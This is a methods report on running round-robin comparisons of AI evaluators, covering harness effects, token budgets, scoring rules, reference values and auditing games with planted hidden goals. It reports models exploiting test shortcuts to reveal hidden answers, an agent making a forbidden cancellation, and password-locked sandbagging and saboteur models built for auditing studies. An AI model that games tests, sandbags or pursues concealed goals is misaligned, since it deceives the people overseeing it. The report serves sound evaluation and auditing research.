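The choice of harness can change scores substantially, as Epoch AI's results on SWE-bench Verified showed. On SWE-bench Pro, a related programming benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026).

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found a still larger effect when it ran five models in three harnesses on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that require web browsing and reading files. One harness was a simple loop, one made a plan before acting, and one divided the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by 28 percentage points between harnesses.

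A software defect made many of Opus's attempts fail in the two more elaborate harnesses, and the gap is 28 points if those attempts are left out but only 14 if they count as wrong. The simple loop also had different web tools from the other two, which may explain part of the gap.

Other studies found smaller effects. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) reports differences of zero to eight points in pass rate between scaffolds, and only the largest was statistically distinguishable from zero. But tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. *PolyWorkBench* (2026) tested eight models in four harnesses on long office tasks in several languages. Changing the harness changed one model's success rate by less than one point and another's by 22.5 points, and no harness was best for all models.

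An organiser can't assume that the harness will have little effect on its shared model's score, even if the model is strong, and can't correct for the effect with a standard figure. The evidence on whether stronger models are less sensitive to the harness is mixed. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, gives a range across harnesses of 20 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and only about four for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, though the second range covers just three harnesses and mixes two models. Starace expected stronger models to be less sensitive, but found that, among Anthropic's models, the strongest gained most from the elaborate harnesses on the harder tasks.

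#### Budget

UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on two simulated attacks, the longer of which has 32 steps. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and the gains had not levelled off at the highest budget.

In the Network's 2025 agent exercise, by contrast, doubling the token budget to 5 million barely helped. Newer models seem to make better use of extra tokens, according to UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*. On the paper's short hacking tasks, the best models' time horizon, at 80% reliability, rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. Extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget.

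Two careful evaluators could therefore report time horizons of 2 and 14 hours for the same model on the same tasks. Stating their budgets would show that the results don't contradict each other, but without that information readers will probably conclude that one of the evaluators is incompetent.

#### Shortcuts

Evaluators also have to decide what to do when a model gets the right result by cheating, for example by finding the file that contains the answers. OpenAI reports that METR's estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers disqualified successes that came from such shortcuts.

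eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) gives GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon as 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. The second figure is beyond the range in which METR considers its test reliable. METR (2026) describes one case in which the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests, and another in which it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. METR believes prompt wording can also affect how often a model cheats, so participants with different harnesses may have different amounts of cheating to judge.

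The protocol has to list what the agent may and may not do on each task, as NIST recommends, and the agent's prompt should include these rules. "No cheating" is too vague, because one evaluator may regard looking up a published solution as research and another may disqualify it.

### A design in three stages

The organiser doesn't have to choose between the two approaches. It can run the exercise in three stages, each of which leaves more to the participants' own methods:

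- **Stage (a):** everyone scores one fixed set of transcripts.
- **Stage (b):** everyone runs the common protocol.
- **Stage (c):** everyone uses their own method within a stated budget.

#### Stage (a): the same transcripts

In this stage, the participants all receive the same records of what the model did and don't run it themselves, so any disagreement must come from the scoring.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) shows how large such disagreement can be. The study used tau2-bench, in which an agent deals with a simulated customer of an airline or a shop and can change the company's database. Im scored each of the agents' 2,160 conversations in several ways. The benchmark's own ("native") scoring compares the final state of the database with the correct one. A judge model reads the transcript without knowing the correct outcome, as it would have to in a real company.

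The judge and native scoring agreed on 56.2% of the conversations. When the judge marked a conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that native scoring failed. In one of them, a customer asked to cancel a booking that the airline's rules did not allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancelled it anyway, the conversation ended politely, and the judge passed it.

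In a round robin, these two methods would have produced very different results. Im's counts imply that the same transcripts had a success rate of 53% under native scoring and 96% under the judge. Two people also labelled a sample of 120 conversations, and their labels imply that the agents handled about 57% of all the requests correctly. Native scoring was therefore much closer to human judgement overall, although it too disagreed with the human labels on nearly a fifth of conversations.

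The main judge was GPT-4.1 mini, a small and now old model, so its leniency is weak evidence about the best judges available today. Im also tried GPT-5.6 Sol on the labelled sample, and it still passed 6 of the 11 conversations in which the agent had made a forbidden change. When Im gave it the company's rules as well, it failed all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the annotators considered entirely correct. The material a judge model is given can therefore matter as much as the choice of model, and participants should report both.

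Human labels are also an imperfect standard. When judging whether the agent had handled the request correctly, the two annotators initially agreed on 84% of conversations, but when judging whether it had followed the company's rules, they agreed on only 65%. Both annotators, one of whom was Im, worked for the same organisation. A round robin could use annotators from three or four participants, and should keep their original labels as well as the ones they later agree on.

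For this stage, the organiser might send out 200 transcripts, including unfinished runs, refusals and suspected cheating, because evaluators are most likely to disagree about those. About 20 hidden duplicates would show how consistent each participant is. The transcripts should come from items that the organiser won't use in later stages, since transcripts may reveal solutions.

#### Stage (b): the common protocol

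This stage is a collaborative study. Everyone uses the same harness, prompts, settings, budget and scoring, and the spread of results is an estimate of the protocol's reproducibility.

Even a strict protocol needs a trial run in at least two organisations. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three harnesses under a locked protocol. In two of the harnesses, the agent and the grading software used different copies of Node, a program that runs JavaScript. In 13 attempts, the agent rebuilt a component with its copy, and the grader then crashed. A participant with a slightly different installation could lose points in the same way.

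#### Stage (c): own method, stated budget

Participants now bring their own harnesses, prompts, tools and elicitation methods. The organiser fixes the model snapshot, the items, the rules on shortcuts and the budget. The items should be new but drawn from the same pool as those in stage (b), so that participants can't tune their harnesses to items they have already seen.

Besides tokens, the organiser should limit attempts and submissions per item, as well as preparation time. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), UK AISI let an agent revise its answer up to 999 times within one attempt, which is a very different test from allowing a single answer. METR once spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning its harnesses for two models, as Starace notes, and few small evaluators could spare that much staff time. Limiting preparation to, say, ten working days would keep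 staff numbers from deciding the comparison.

Participants should record how many tokens each solved item took. The organiser can then plot success against token budget for every participant from a single set of runs, and see whether one evaluator's harness solves more items or only uses fewer tokens to solve the same ones. This works only if the harness doesn't show the agent its budget, because an agent may change its approach to avoid running out of tokens.

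Each participant scores its own transcripts from this stage, but the organiser should also score all of them with the common scoring rule. Otherwise the results would again mix the effect of elicitation with the effect of scoring.

#### An example

The percentages below are invented. The transcripts in stage (a) have a success rate of 51% under the organiser's common scoring rule, and repeat runs by one participant vary by about two percentage points.

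| Participant | (a) Own scoring of the fixed transcripts | (b) Common protocol | (c) Own method, common scoring | (c) Own method, own scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 52 | 50 | 51 | 52 |
| P2 | 61 | 51 | 52 | 62 |
| P3 | 51 | 50 | 63 | 63 |
| P4 | 52 | 41 | 42 | 43 |

If each evaluator published its own result, readers would see only the last column. From that column, P2 and P3 appear to have got equally good performance out of the model, and P4 appears to be poor at elicitation.

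But the other columns show that P2's scoring is lenient. It gave the fixed transcripts ten points more than the common rule did, and its advantage in stage (c) disappears when the organiser rescores its transcripts. P3 scores transcripts like everyone else and gets a normal result with the common protocol, so its 63% reflects better elicitation. That figure may even be the best estimate of what the model can do, which matters for the choice of reference value.

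P4 scores transcripts normally but is nine points low in stage (b), where it used the same harness as the others. It probably has an access or installation problem, such as a host that cuts off long answers. That problem would also lower its result in stage (c), so nobody can judge its elicitation until it has fixed the problem and run the test again.

Subtracting each participant's leniency in stage (a) from its final score, without rescoring anything, works for P2 here. It would fail if P2 were lenient only about unfinished tasks and its own harness left more tasks unfinished than the organiser's did.

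An organiser that can't afford all three stages should choose according to the purpose of the exercise. A collaborative study needs stage (b), while a proficiency test or key comparison needs stage (c). Stage (a) is worth keeping in any of these exercises because it requires little computing and no access to the shared model. Im spent about $93 generating all 2,160 conversations and running the main judges.

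### What participants register and submit

Pre-registration means committing to a method before seeing the results. It prevents a participant from trying five scoring rules and submitting the most flattering score. In stage (c), however, participants can't fix their prompts before they have access to the model, because elicitation consists of trying things out. They should therefore register the plan first and then the finished harness.

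| When | What the participant deposits with the organiser |
|---|---|
| Before access to the model | How it will search for good prompts and tools; its scoring rules, including those for refusals, shortcuts and failed requests; the number of runs; how it will combine them into one result |
| Before it receives the test items | The finished harness, identified by its commit hash (a code for one exact version of the software); prompts, settings and budget; a list of the variants it tried |
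| With its result | The score for every item and attempt; the uncertainty; complete logs; tokens, cost and time; every departure from the plan |

Participants need items for tuning between the first two deposits. As a starting point, the Network recommends using 70 to 80% of a benchmark's items for tuning and keeping 20 to 30% for the final score. With 250 items, that would leave only 50 to 75 for comparing participants, which is too few to detect modest differences. The Network says the number of tuning items usually matters more than the percentage, so an organiser could use 50 items for tuning and 200 for the final score.

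Participants will depart from their plans, and the organiser should expect them to say so. Starace's study is a good example. Starace had promised to switch on the models' reasoning modes, but ran everything with reasoning off to control costs, and completed only 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs. Because Starace lists these changes and the reasons for them, readers can see that the results don't apply to models with reasoning switched on.

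#### The form

The organiser can take much of the submission form from *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Under this standard, evaluators should report the exact model version, the active safeguards, the elicitation techniques, the number of items and runs, and the uncertainty. If people scored the answers, evaluators should report how far the scorers agreed with one another. If a model scored them, evaluators should name it and state whether anyone compared its scores with human ones. They should also state what results would have proved their conclusions wrong, and whether they registered these conditions in advance.

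McCaslin and colleagues wrote their standard for developers' reports on their own models, so a round robin can leave out some fields, such as how well humans do on the test. The form needs more detail on budgets, and OpenAI's list is better for that. It covers turns, tokens, retries, time and cost, including the expected cost of each successful solution where that applies.

The logs should contain everything the model received and produced, including error messages and tool responses. Participants who used a judge model should submit its logs too. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) names missing context as the most common obstacle to log analysis.

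*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why a final score is not enough. Models did unexpectedly badly on a set of hacking challenges, and the transcripts showed that agents sometimes refused to carry out important steps. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found some refusals but missed others that were worded differently. Participants in a round-robin would need the logs to tell whether one participant's prompt provokes more refusals than another's.

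A participant that regards its harness as a trade secret can give the code and logs to the organiser alone, as long as the organiser is allowed to rescore the transcripts and describe the cause of a large deviation in general terms.

#### A shared data format

Participants' software stores results in different ways, and converting them by hand can introduce mistakes. IBM's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes EveryEvalEver, a shared format developed by researchers at IBM, Hugging Face, the Technical University of Munich and elsewhere. Each record lists who produced the result, which model they tested and how they accessed it, what settings they used, and how to interpret the score. It can also include the model's answer to every item.

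A converter translates results from three widely used programs, including Inspect, the UK institute's software. It does not support Moonshot, which Singapore used in the joint tests, so Moonshot users might have to write their own converter. The format suits text tests of single models best and only partly supports multi-agent systems, so an organiser would need to add fields for tools and budgets.

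EveryEvalEver keeps both records when two results conflict, as a round robin needs to. But it also accepts incomplete records. In the project's data, where disclosure was optional, model providers stated the temperature less than a quarter of the time and named the platform that served the model just 2% of the time. The organiser of a round robin should reject forms with blank fields, but accept "unknown" if the participant explains why.

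### When participants may debug together

Joint debugging is the quickest way to find faults, as the 2024 pilot showed, but the participants' results are then no longer independent. Any error they share will remain, and the spread of their results will be too small.

Before anyone receives the test items, participants should debug together as much as they like. They can try out the common harness on practice items, read one another's transcripts and ask the organiser to clarify the protocol.

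From the release of the items until the last submission, participants should not exchange scores, transcripts or code. Each may debug its own software. Questions about the protocol go to the organiser, who sends the question and the answer to everyone without naming who asked. If a participant's connection to the model fails, the organiser can help fix it using the check items, whose scores don't count towards the result.

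In a proficiency test, the organiser should keep the results of stage (a) to itself until the end. If P2 learns after stage (a) that its scoring is lenient, it will correct it, and stage (c) will no longer show how P2 normally works. P4's fault needs correcting before stage (c), which would otherwise be a waste of money. After stage (b), the organiser can ask all participants to check their access again, without saying whose result looked wrong or by how much. P4's original result in stage (b) still counts.

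Once everyone has submitted, the participants can share their logs, look for the causes of gaps between their results and rerun the test. Only the original results should go into the statistics. In the pilot, for example, the institutes could have swapped prompts to look for the cause of their nine-point gap on SQuAD2.0.

Only a fault in the common harness justifies interrupting a stage. If a participant discovers halfway through that the harness marks correct answers wrong, the participant should tell the organiser, who corrects the harness for everyone. If the logs contain the full answers, rescoring them is enough. If the fault affected what the model saw or did, everyone has to run the stage again, preferably on reserve items.

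## Choosing the value that results are compared with

The choice of reference value can decide which participants appear to be wrong. In the three-stage example, four participants used their own methods and scored 51, 52, 63 and 42% under common scoring. If the reference value is the median, 51.5%, P3's 63% is 11.5 points too high. If it is the highest sound result, P3's score is exactly right and the others are too low. The organiser should state in the signed plan how it will choose the reference value, before participants have scores they may want to defend.

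No frontier model has a certified score. ISO 13528, ISO's statistical standard for proficiency testing, describes five ways of assigning a value (ISO, 2015), and the newer edition keeps them all (ISO, 2022). The value can come from a sample made with known contents, a certified material, one expert laboratory, several expert laboratories or the participants themselves. Each method has an AI counterpart, but none works for every purpose.

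### Certified models and expert evaluators

A certified reference material is a substance whose composition a recognised body has measured and guaranteed, with a stated uncertainty. The AI version would be a set of downloadable weights with a fixed harness, items and budget, and a certificate giving the score as, say, 58 ± 1%. The certificate would have to cover the harness because the same weights can score differently in a different harness.

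No organisation certifies scores for AI models. If one did, participants might recognise the model and look up its score, a problem that ISO also notes for chemicals. ISO also warns that the heavy processing used to keep certified materials stable can make them behave differently from ordinary samples. Similarly, the AI models that are easiest to preserve are old ones with downloadable weights, and an evaluator that handles an old chat model well may still mishandle a new agent.

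A model with a certified score could help set the reference value for the shared model. A laboratory may measure a test sample and a certified material side by side, then add the difference to the certified value. Similarly, if an expert evaluator finds that the shared model scores seven points more than a model certified at 58%, the reference value is 65%. Any error that affects both models equally cancels out, but a harness often helps one model more than another, so in practice some error would remain.

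ISO also accepts a value from a single laboratory that uses a fully described reference method and averages enough repeat measurements. Some methods in chemistry are accurate enough for this, but none in AI evaluation are, so the value would depend on the reputation of whoever produced it. The developer knows the model best, but if it supplied the value, every deviation would be a disagreement with the developer. If OpenAI's figure of just over 25% for o3 on FrontierMath had been the reference value, Epoch AI's 10% would have looked like a 15-point error, although the two had tested different versions of the model.

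A single source for the comparison value works better for a common protocol, where everyone should get the same number. An organiser that isn't a participant can run the protocol twenty times before the round and use the average. If single runs have a standard deviation of two points, the random error in that average is about half a point. The main danger is a fault in the organiser's own installation, which would make every correct result look wrong.

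A value agreed by a panel of experts is less affected by one organisation's mistakes. But Thompson and colleagues warn that getting experts to agree on a value precise enough to be useful takes about as much work as certifying a reference material, and that experts who use routine procedures do no better on average than most other participants. In AI, the organisations with the best claim to be experts are also the ones an organiser most wants as participants.

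Experts are most useful in stage (a), where everyone scores the same transcripts. A panel can read each transcript slowly, discuss the disputed ones and supply labels that don't depend on any participant's judge model. Some disputes will remain, as they did between the two annotators in Im's study.

### Models with a planted property

A chemist who adds a weighed amount of lead to lead-free flour knows how much lead the flour contains without measuring it. The AI counterpart of this flour is a "model organism", a model that researchers have trained to have a particular hidden property, such as a secret goal. In an auditing game, evaluators who don't know the property try to find it.

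#### The 2025 game and its successors

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic describe the best-known auditing game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to please reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal that goal. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the goal, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

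The three successful teams in the auditing game had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth had only API access. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the techniques in the game was the sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. Teams identified the model's goal by inspecting the active features. The game also introduced a technique that doesn't require access to the model's internals. The auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of a reply, because the model may reveal things in the user's role that it has learned to hide as an assistant.

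This game was close to a round robin because it had four teams, one model and a known answer. But the teams had unequal access, so the fourth team's failure is weak evidence about its skill. The game also didn't include a model without a hidden goal, so it couldn't show whether a team would have wrongly reported one. A team also can't play again once it has learned the answer. Anthropic later gave the same model to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. A single agent solved the game in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%, according to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. Searching the training data and using interpretability tools were key to winning, so an evaluator with only API access would be at a large disadvantage.

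*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a much harder game that UK AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic ran together. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged by doing badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, though two of them behaved oddly, for example by switching languages, which might attract suspicion.

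After 160 person-hours, the auditing team had classified one of the five models correctly. It judged each model that wasn't sandbagging more than 90% likely to be doing so, and the only model it recommended deploying was one of the two sandbaggers. After another 80 hours, this time with permission to train the models, the team had classified two correctly.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a far better result. In a game with five models, three of which sabotaged Anthropic's work, a human auditor at the company correctly classified all five within two hours. The auditor worked from transcripts that an AI agent had generated. The agent's summary and scores exposed only one saboteur, and the auditor found the other two by reading the most suspicious transcripts.

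Nobody had trained the sabotaging models to hide what they did, whereas the sandbagging models imitated a weaker model so well that their wrong answers looked natural. The two results therefore can't be used to compare the auditors' skill. A round robin would allow that comparison because all participants would examine the same models.

#### Running a known-answer test

An organiser needs clean models as well as flawed ones, because an evaluator who always reports a problem would otherwise get full marks. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor had to describe a model's hidden quirk or conclude that there was none. It correctly concluded that an ordinary Llama model had no quirk only 49% of the time under one prompt and 53% under another.

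Five models are too few to distinguish good evaluators from lucky ones. Someone who tossed a coin for each model would classify at least four of the five correctly 19% of the time. With 20 models, the chance of getting at least 15 right by coin tosses is 2%. Sheshadri and colleagues have released 56 models with 14 planted behaviours. These are convenient for practice, but a real round needs new models because the answers for these are public.

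Training doesn't add a known quantity of a behaviour to a model in the way that an organiser can add a known weight of lead to a sample. Sheshadri and colleagues had to measure afterwards how strongly each model showed the behaviour they had planted. The organiser can therefore reliably tell from the training whether a model has the behaviour, but not how often the model shows it. If a model hides an ability unless it is given a password, the organiser can measure how much it is hiding by running the test with and without the password. Taylor and colleagues counted a model as a sandbagger only if the password raised its score by at least ten points on at least one test.

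An organiser that hosts the shared model could create a more precisely known difference in scores by adding software that changes some of the model's answers. The software might, for instance, substitute a plausible wrong answer on 20 of 200 items, chosen at random and kept secret. If the unaltered model scores 60%, the altered one should score about 54%, and every participant that tests both should find a gap of about six points. This would suit single questions better than agent tasks, where the agent might detect and correct the substitution.

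*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) uses added software of this kind to test whether GPT-6 Astra can find planted flaws in medical models. The researchers made each flawed model reply in the same format as its clean version, and removed anything from error messages that might reveal the added software. They also logged every call to see whether the auditor had tried to inspect the software instead of querying the model. An organiser whose participants use AI agents as auditors needs the same precautions.

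### Whether success on a built model carries over

ISO cautions that in chemical testing, a pure material added to a sample often "extracts more readily" than the same substance occurring there naturally. For example, a laboratory may recover all the lead that the organiser stirred into the flour but miss some of the lead that the wheat took up from the soil.

Szablewski and colleagues tested for a similar effect in AI models. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless habits in small models, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They adjusted the training so that all the models given the same habit showed it about equally often. They then applied activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's internal activity. On average, the oracles identified the habit in 41% of trials on the directly trained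 models, but in only 16% on models that had picked up the habit by imitating the answers of a model already trained to have it. The habit was often hardest to find when the researchers had mixed it into the model's normal training data, the method closest to how an unplanned habit would arise.

Those models were tiny by current standards, and the tools required access to their internals. But Sheshadri and colleagues found a similar pattern with an AI investigator whose best tools didn't need that access, on versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51% of attempts on the easiest type of model and 22% on the hardest, although the types had the same behaviours and differed only in training method. An organiser could therefore more than double participants' success rates by choosing an easier training method.

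Training can also damage a model in ways that affect the audit. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 models with a planted decision rule. On average, the models kept 86% of the original model's score for chat quality but only 47% of its score for how natural its reasoning looked. One interpretability tool's success improved most on the models whose knowledge and chat quality recovered most after retraining, which suggests that damage can make the planted rule harder to spot. Wang and colleagues recommend comparing each model with its original on general knowledge, chat quality and naturalness. An organiser could reject any model that has changed too much.

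Built models can also be harder to assess than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues directly trained their sandbagging models to underperform, so the models never had to reason about it. A model that had developed the strategy by itself might reveal it in its written reasoning. However, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) cautions that abilities behind a password may be easier to elicit than naturally hidden ones.

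Success on a model with a planted property is weak evidence that an evaluator would find a similar problem in an ordinary model. Failure is more informative, at least when other participants found the property. Comparing evaluators with each other is fairer than judging them by their absolute success rates, since they all face the same artificial difficulty, but even their ranking may depend on the training method used to plant the property. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that helped on easy models often made results worse on hard ones. The organiser should plant each property by at least two different training methods and report the results separately.

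### What a consensus can and can't correct

For an ordinary benchmark score, the easiest reference value to obtain is the median of the participants' own results, which requires no extra measurements. Thompson and colleagues describe consensus among participants as the most widely used method in chemistry. Participants accept it readily because it gives none of them a higher status than the others, and it is usually close to independent reference values.

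A single bad result also has little effect on a median. If four participants report 62, 63, 63 and 64% and a parsing fault reduces the fifth participant's score to 30%, the mean falls to 56.4% but the median is still 63%.

Using the participants' consensus as the reference value works less well in small groups. Thompson and colleagues consider the consensus undesirably uncertain with fewer than about 15 participants, and an AI round robin will probably have three to ten. By ISO's formula, if eight participants' scores have a standard deviation of four points, their consensus is uncertain by about 1.8 points. ISO relays advice that a scheme with few participants should take its reference value from reliable independent measurements instead.

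#### Shared errors

A larger group would not help if its members made the same mistake. Suppose the correct score is 70%, and five of eight participants use an open-source harness with a fault that lowers scores by about eight points. They report 61, 62, 62, 63 and 63%, while the three with other harnesses report 69, 70 and 71%. The median is 63%, so the organiser would record deviations of six to eight points for the three participants whose scores were about right. Thompson and colleagues describe this unfairness. They call an undetected common bias rare except in small groups that use the same method, and most AI round robins would be groups of that kind.

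Judge models create the same danger. If eight participants had all used the lenient judge model from Im's study, their scores would have been very close together and nearly 40 points too high.

The organiser should therefore use the submission forms to count independent methods as well as participants. In the example with the faulty harness, the organiser could take one value per harness. If the other three participants each used a different harness, the four values would be 62, 69, 70 and 71%, with a median of 69.5%. Taking one value per harness won't help if different harnesses send their transcripts to the same judge.

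Plotting the scores first is also worthwhile, because two clusters suggest that participants used different methods or that some misunderstood an instruction. ISO wants the organiser to resolve the cause before calculating anything.

The best protection is a value that doesn't come from the participants. For example, the organiser could have people mark a set of transcripts by hand and get 68%, with an uncertainty of 1.5 points, while the participants' consensus is 63%, with an uncertainty of 1.8. The difference is 5 points, with an uncertainty of √(1.5² + 1.8²), or 2.3 points. ISO says to investigate when the difference is more than twice its uncertainty, and here it is just over. The cause could be an error in the hand marking, or a fault in a harness or judge model that most participants share.

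#### Why agreement is not validity

*Accuracy-Based Surveys*, an article by Westgard on medical laboratories, points out that when a test sample behaves differently from a patient's, agreeing with other laboratories doesn't prove that a result is accurate, because they could all be wrong.

Even an accurate score can come from an invalid test, one that doesn't measure what people use it to measure. Eight evaluators could agree on an accurate count of the multiple-choice questions about pathogens that a model answers correctly, but that count would be weak evidence of whether the model could help someone in a laboratory. Wrong answers in the official key can also lead evaluators to agree on a misleading score, since they all mark against the same key. A round robin can show that evaluators carry out a test consistently, but showing that the test is valid requires other evidence, such as a comparison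 with how people perform when they use the model for the real task.

Consensus is most appropriate for quantities that a procedure defines. ISO's example is leachable metal in soil, the amount that a specified treatment washes out. A different treatment gives a different and equally legitimate figure. Similarly, a benchmark score under a common protocol is the share of specified items that a model solves with a specified harness and budget. No truer value exists, so the consensus is a reasonable reference once the organiser has ruled out faults in carrying out the protocol.

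### The best result that survives review

The highest sound result is a better reference than the median for what a model can do at its best. Weak prompts, missing tools and small budgets all lower the score, and an evaluator can seldom raise it above the model's real ability except through luck, a scoring error or a shortcut. If three evaluators get 50% and a fourth gets a sound 63%, the model can score 63%, and the other three all missed something. When the highest sound result is the reference value, the gap between it and any lower score is a shortfall in elicitation.

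Even a model's developers may not know its full ability. One of the sandbagging models in the game by Taylor and colleagues solved 13 percentage points more of the InterCode hacking tasks with its password than without it. After training on a single correct example, it solved 35 points more. The score with the password was supposed to represent the model's full ability, but it was far too low. Any best result is therefore a lower bound on ability, and applies only to the methods and budget that the protocol allowed.

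Using the highest score as the reference value rewards mistakes and cheating that raise scores. Taylor and colleagues also trained models on one example of a tic-tac-toe game, and most of them then scored close to 100%. The opponent always responded the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves it had seen. METR's two very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol showed that shortcuts matter just as much with stronger models.

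The organiser should therefore rescore all results by the common rule and have human reviewers read the transcripts of successful attempts, starting with those from the participant with the highest score. The reviewers should not know whose transcripts they are reading. Suppose the top three scores are 63%, 61% and 54%. The reviewers reject enough successes that relied on shortcuts to reduce the first score to 55%, so they go on to the second, which falls only to 60%. They can stop there, because the remaining scores are all 54% or lower and review can only reduce them.

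The highest score may also be partly due to luck, which needs a separate check. If eight equally good evaluators have random errors with a standard deviation of two points, the highest score will be almost three points too high on average. The organiser should therefore have the winning set-up run again on reserve items of the same difficulty and use the new score as the reference value. If review or the rerun removes most of the advantage, the participant may have had a lenient scorer or a lucky run.

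### Propensities such as deception

A propensity evaluation measures how often a model does something, such as deceive its user, rather than whether it can. The rate depends heavily on the situations in the test. Two of the saboteurs that Treutlein and colleagues built committed clear sabotage in under 1% of coding tasks from ordinary users, although they had learned to sabotage Anthropic's internal work. A test made up of ordinary users' tasks would give a very different rate from one made up of Anthropic's internal work. Treutlein and colleagues consider their audit's absolute scores "not meaningful" because the scores depend on an arbitrary and adversarial mix of prompts.

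Evaluators can sometimes know that a particular statement is false. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), a model plays a text adventure that ends automatically when the model wins. If the model stops the game itself and claims to have completed it, the claim must be false, so evaluators don't need a judge to check it. This gives a reference for scoring each claim but not for the model's general honesty, because the model may have made an honest mistake and another game would produce a different rate of false claims.

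The rate of deception in real use is the best candidate for a reference outside the protocol. However, normally only the developer or host could measure it, from private conversations, and someone would still have to decide which conversations were deceptive. The rate would also change as people used the model for different things. For a first round robin, there is probably no usable reference for propensities apart from the protocol. If all participants follow the same protocol, the organiser can use the median of their results, as long as the report names the protocol whenever it gives the rate. If participants use their own scenarios, even a thirty-point gap between their results may not mean that anyone made an error.

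### Matching the reference value to the purpose

Reporting only the spread of results is better than publishing deviations from a reference value that nobody can defend. For example, if there are three or four participants and no independent reference value, the organiser can report that scores ranged from 51% to 63% without declaring any of them correct.

| Purpose | Reference value | When to report only the spread |
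|---|---|---|
| Check whether participants can reproduce a common protocol (collaborative study) | Average of the organiser's repeated runs, checked against the participants' median | The two values conflict and nobody can explain why |
| Compare how participants score the same transcripts | Labels from an expert panel | The experts disagree with one another as much as the participants do |
| Test whether participants can find a hidden property | The property the organiser planted, with clean models for comparison | Not necessary, because the organiser knows the answer |
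| Find out what a model can do at its best (proficiency test or key comparison) | Highest result that survives transcript review and a rerun | The logs are too incomplete for review |
| Measure a propensity under a common protocol | Participants' median, for that protocol only | There are fewer than five participants, or the scores form unexplained clusters |
| Measure a propensity with each participant's own scenarios | None | Always, with a description of each participant's scenarios |

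## Calculating each evaluator's deviation, with a worked example

The organiser calculates a participant's deviation by subtracting the reference value from the participant's result. To judge whether the deviation is large, the organiser can compare it with the accuracy that users of the results need, or with the uncertainties that the participant and the organiser report for their figures.

### The formulas

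Let x be a participant's result and X the reference value. Each has a standard uncertainty, u, which is the standard deviation of its likely errors. The expanded uncertainty, U, is normally twice u, and the true value should lie within U of the result about 95% of the time.

| Quantity | Formula | Usual limits, ignoring the sign | What it tells a reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | d = x − X | None | How far the result is from the reference value |
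| Uncertainty of the deviation | u(d) = √(u(x)² + u(X)²) | None | How much of d could be error in either figure |
| z-score | z = d ÷ σ | Up to 2 acceptable, 2 to 3 a warning, 3 or more calls for action | Whether the result is accurate enough for its purpose |
| En number | En = d ÷ √(U(x)² + U(X)²) | Below 1 acceptable | Whether the stated uncertainties can explain the deviation |

The limits are those in Eurachem's *Understanding PT performance assessment*, a leaflet for laboratories.

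Suppose a participant reports 66% with a standard uncertainty of 1.2 points, and the reference value is 62% with a standard uncertainty of 0.9 points. The deviation is +4 points, and its standard uncertainty is √(1.2² + 0.9²), or 1.5 points. If σ is 2.5 points, z is 4 ÷ 2.5, or 1.6, which is acceptable. The expanded uncertainties are 2.4 and 1.8 points, so En is 4 ÷ √(2.4² + 1.8²), or 1.3, which is unacceptable. The result is accurate enough to use, but the participant has probably overlooked a source of error.

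The organiser fixes σ before the exercise. According to Thompson and colleagues, σ should describe how accurate laboratories need to be, which is accurate enough that decisions based on their results are seldom wrong, but not so accurate that the measurements cost too much. They advise against using the spread of the participants' own results as σ, because about 95% of participants would then get an acceptable score however bad the results were.

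AI evaluation has no accepted value for σ. The organiser could ask the people who will use the scores how large an error would change their decisions. If they say five points, σ should be 2.5, so that a five-point deviation gives a z-score of 2. A government that wants to know whether a model has crossed a threshold may need a smaller σ, and it can recalculate the z-scores from the published deviations.

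The z-score suits a proficiency test, and En suits a key comparison, in which each institute also has to defend its stated uncertainty. A participant can lower En by claiming a larger uncertainty, so the organiser should print d and U beside it.

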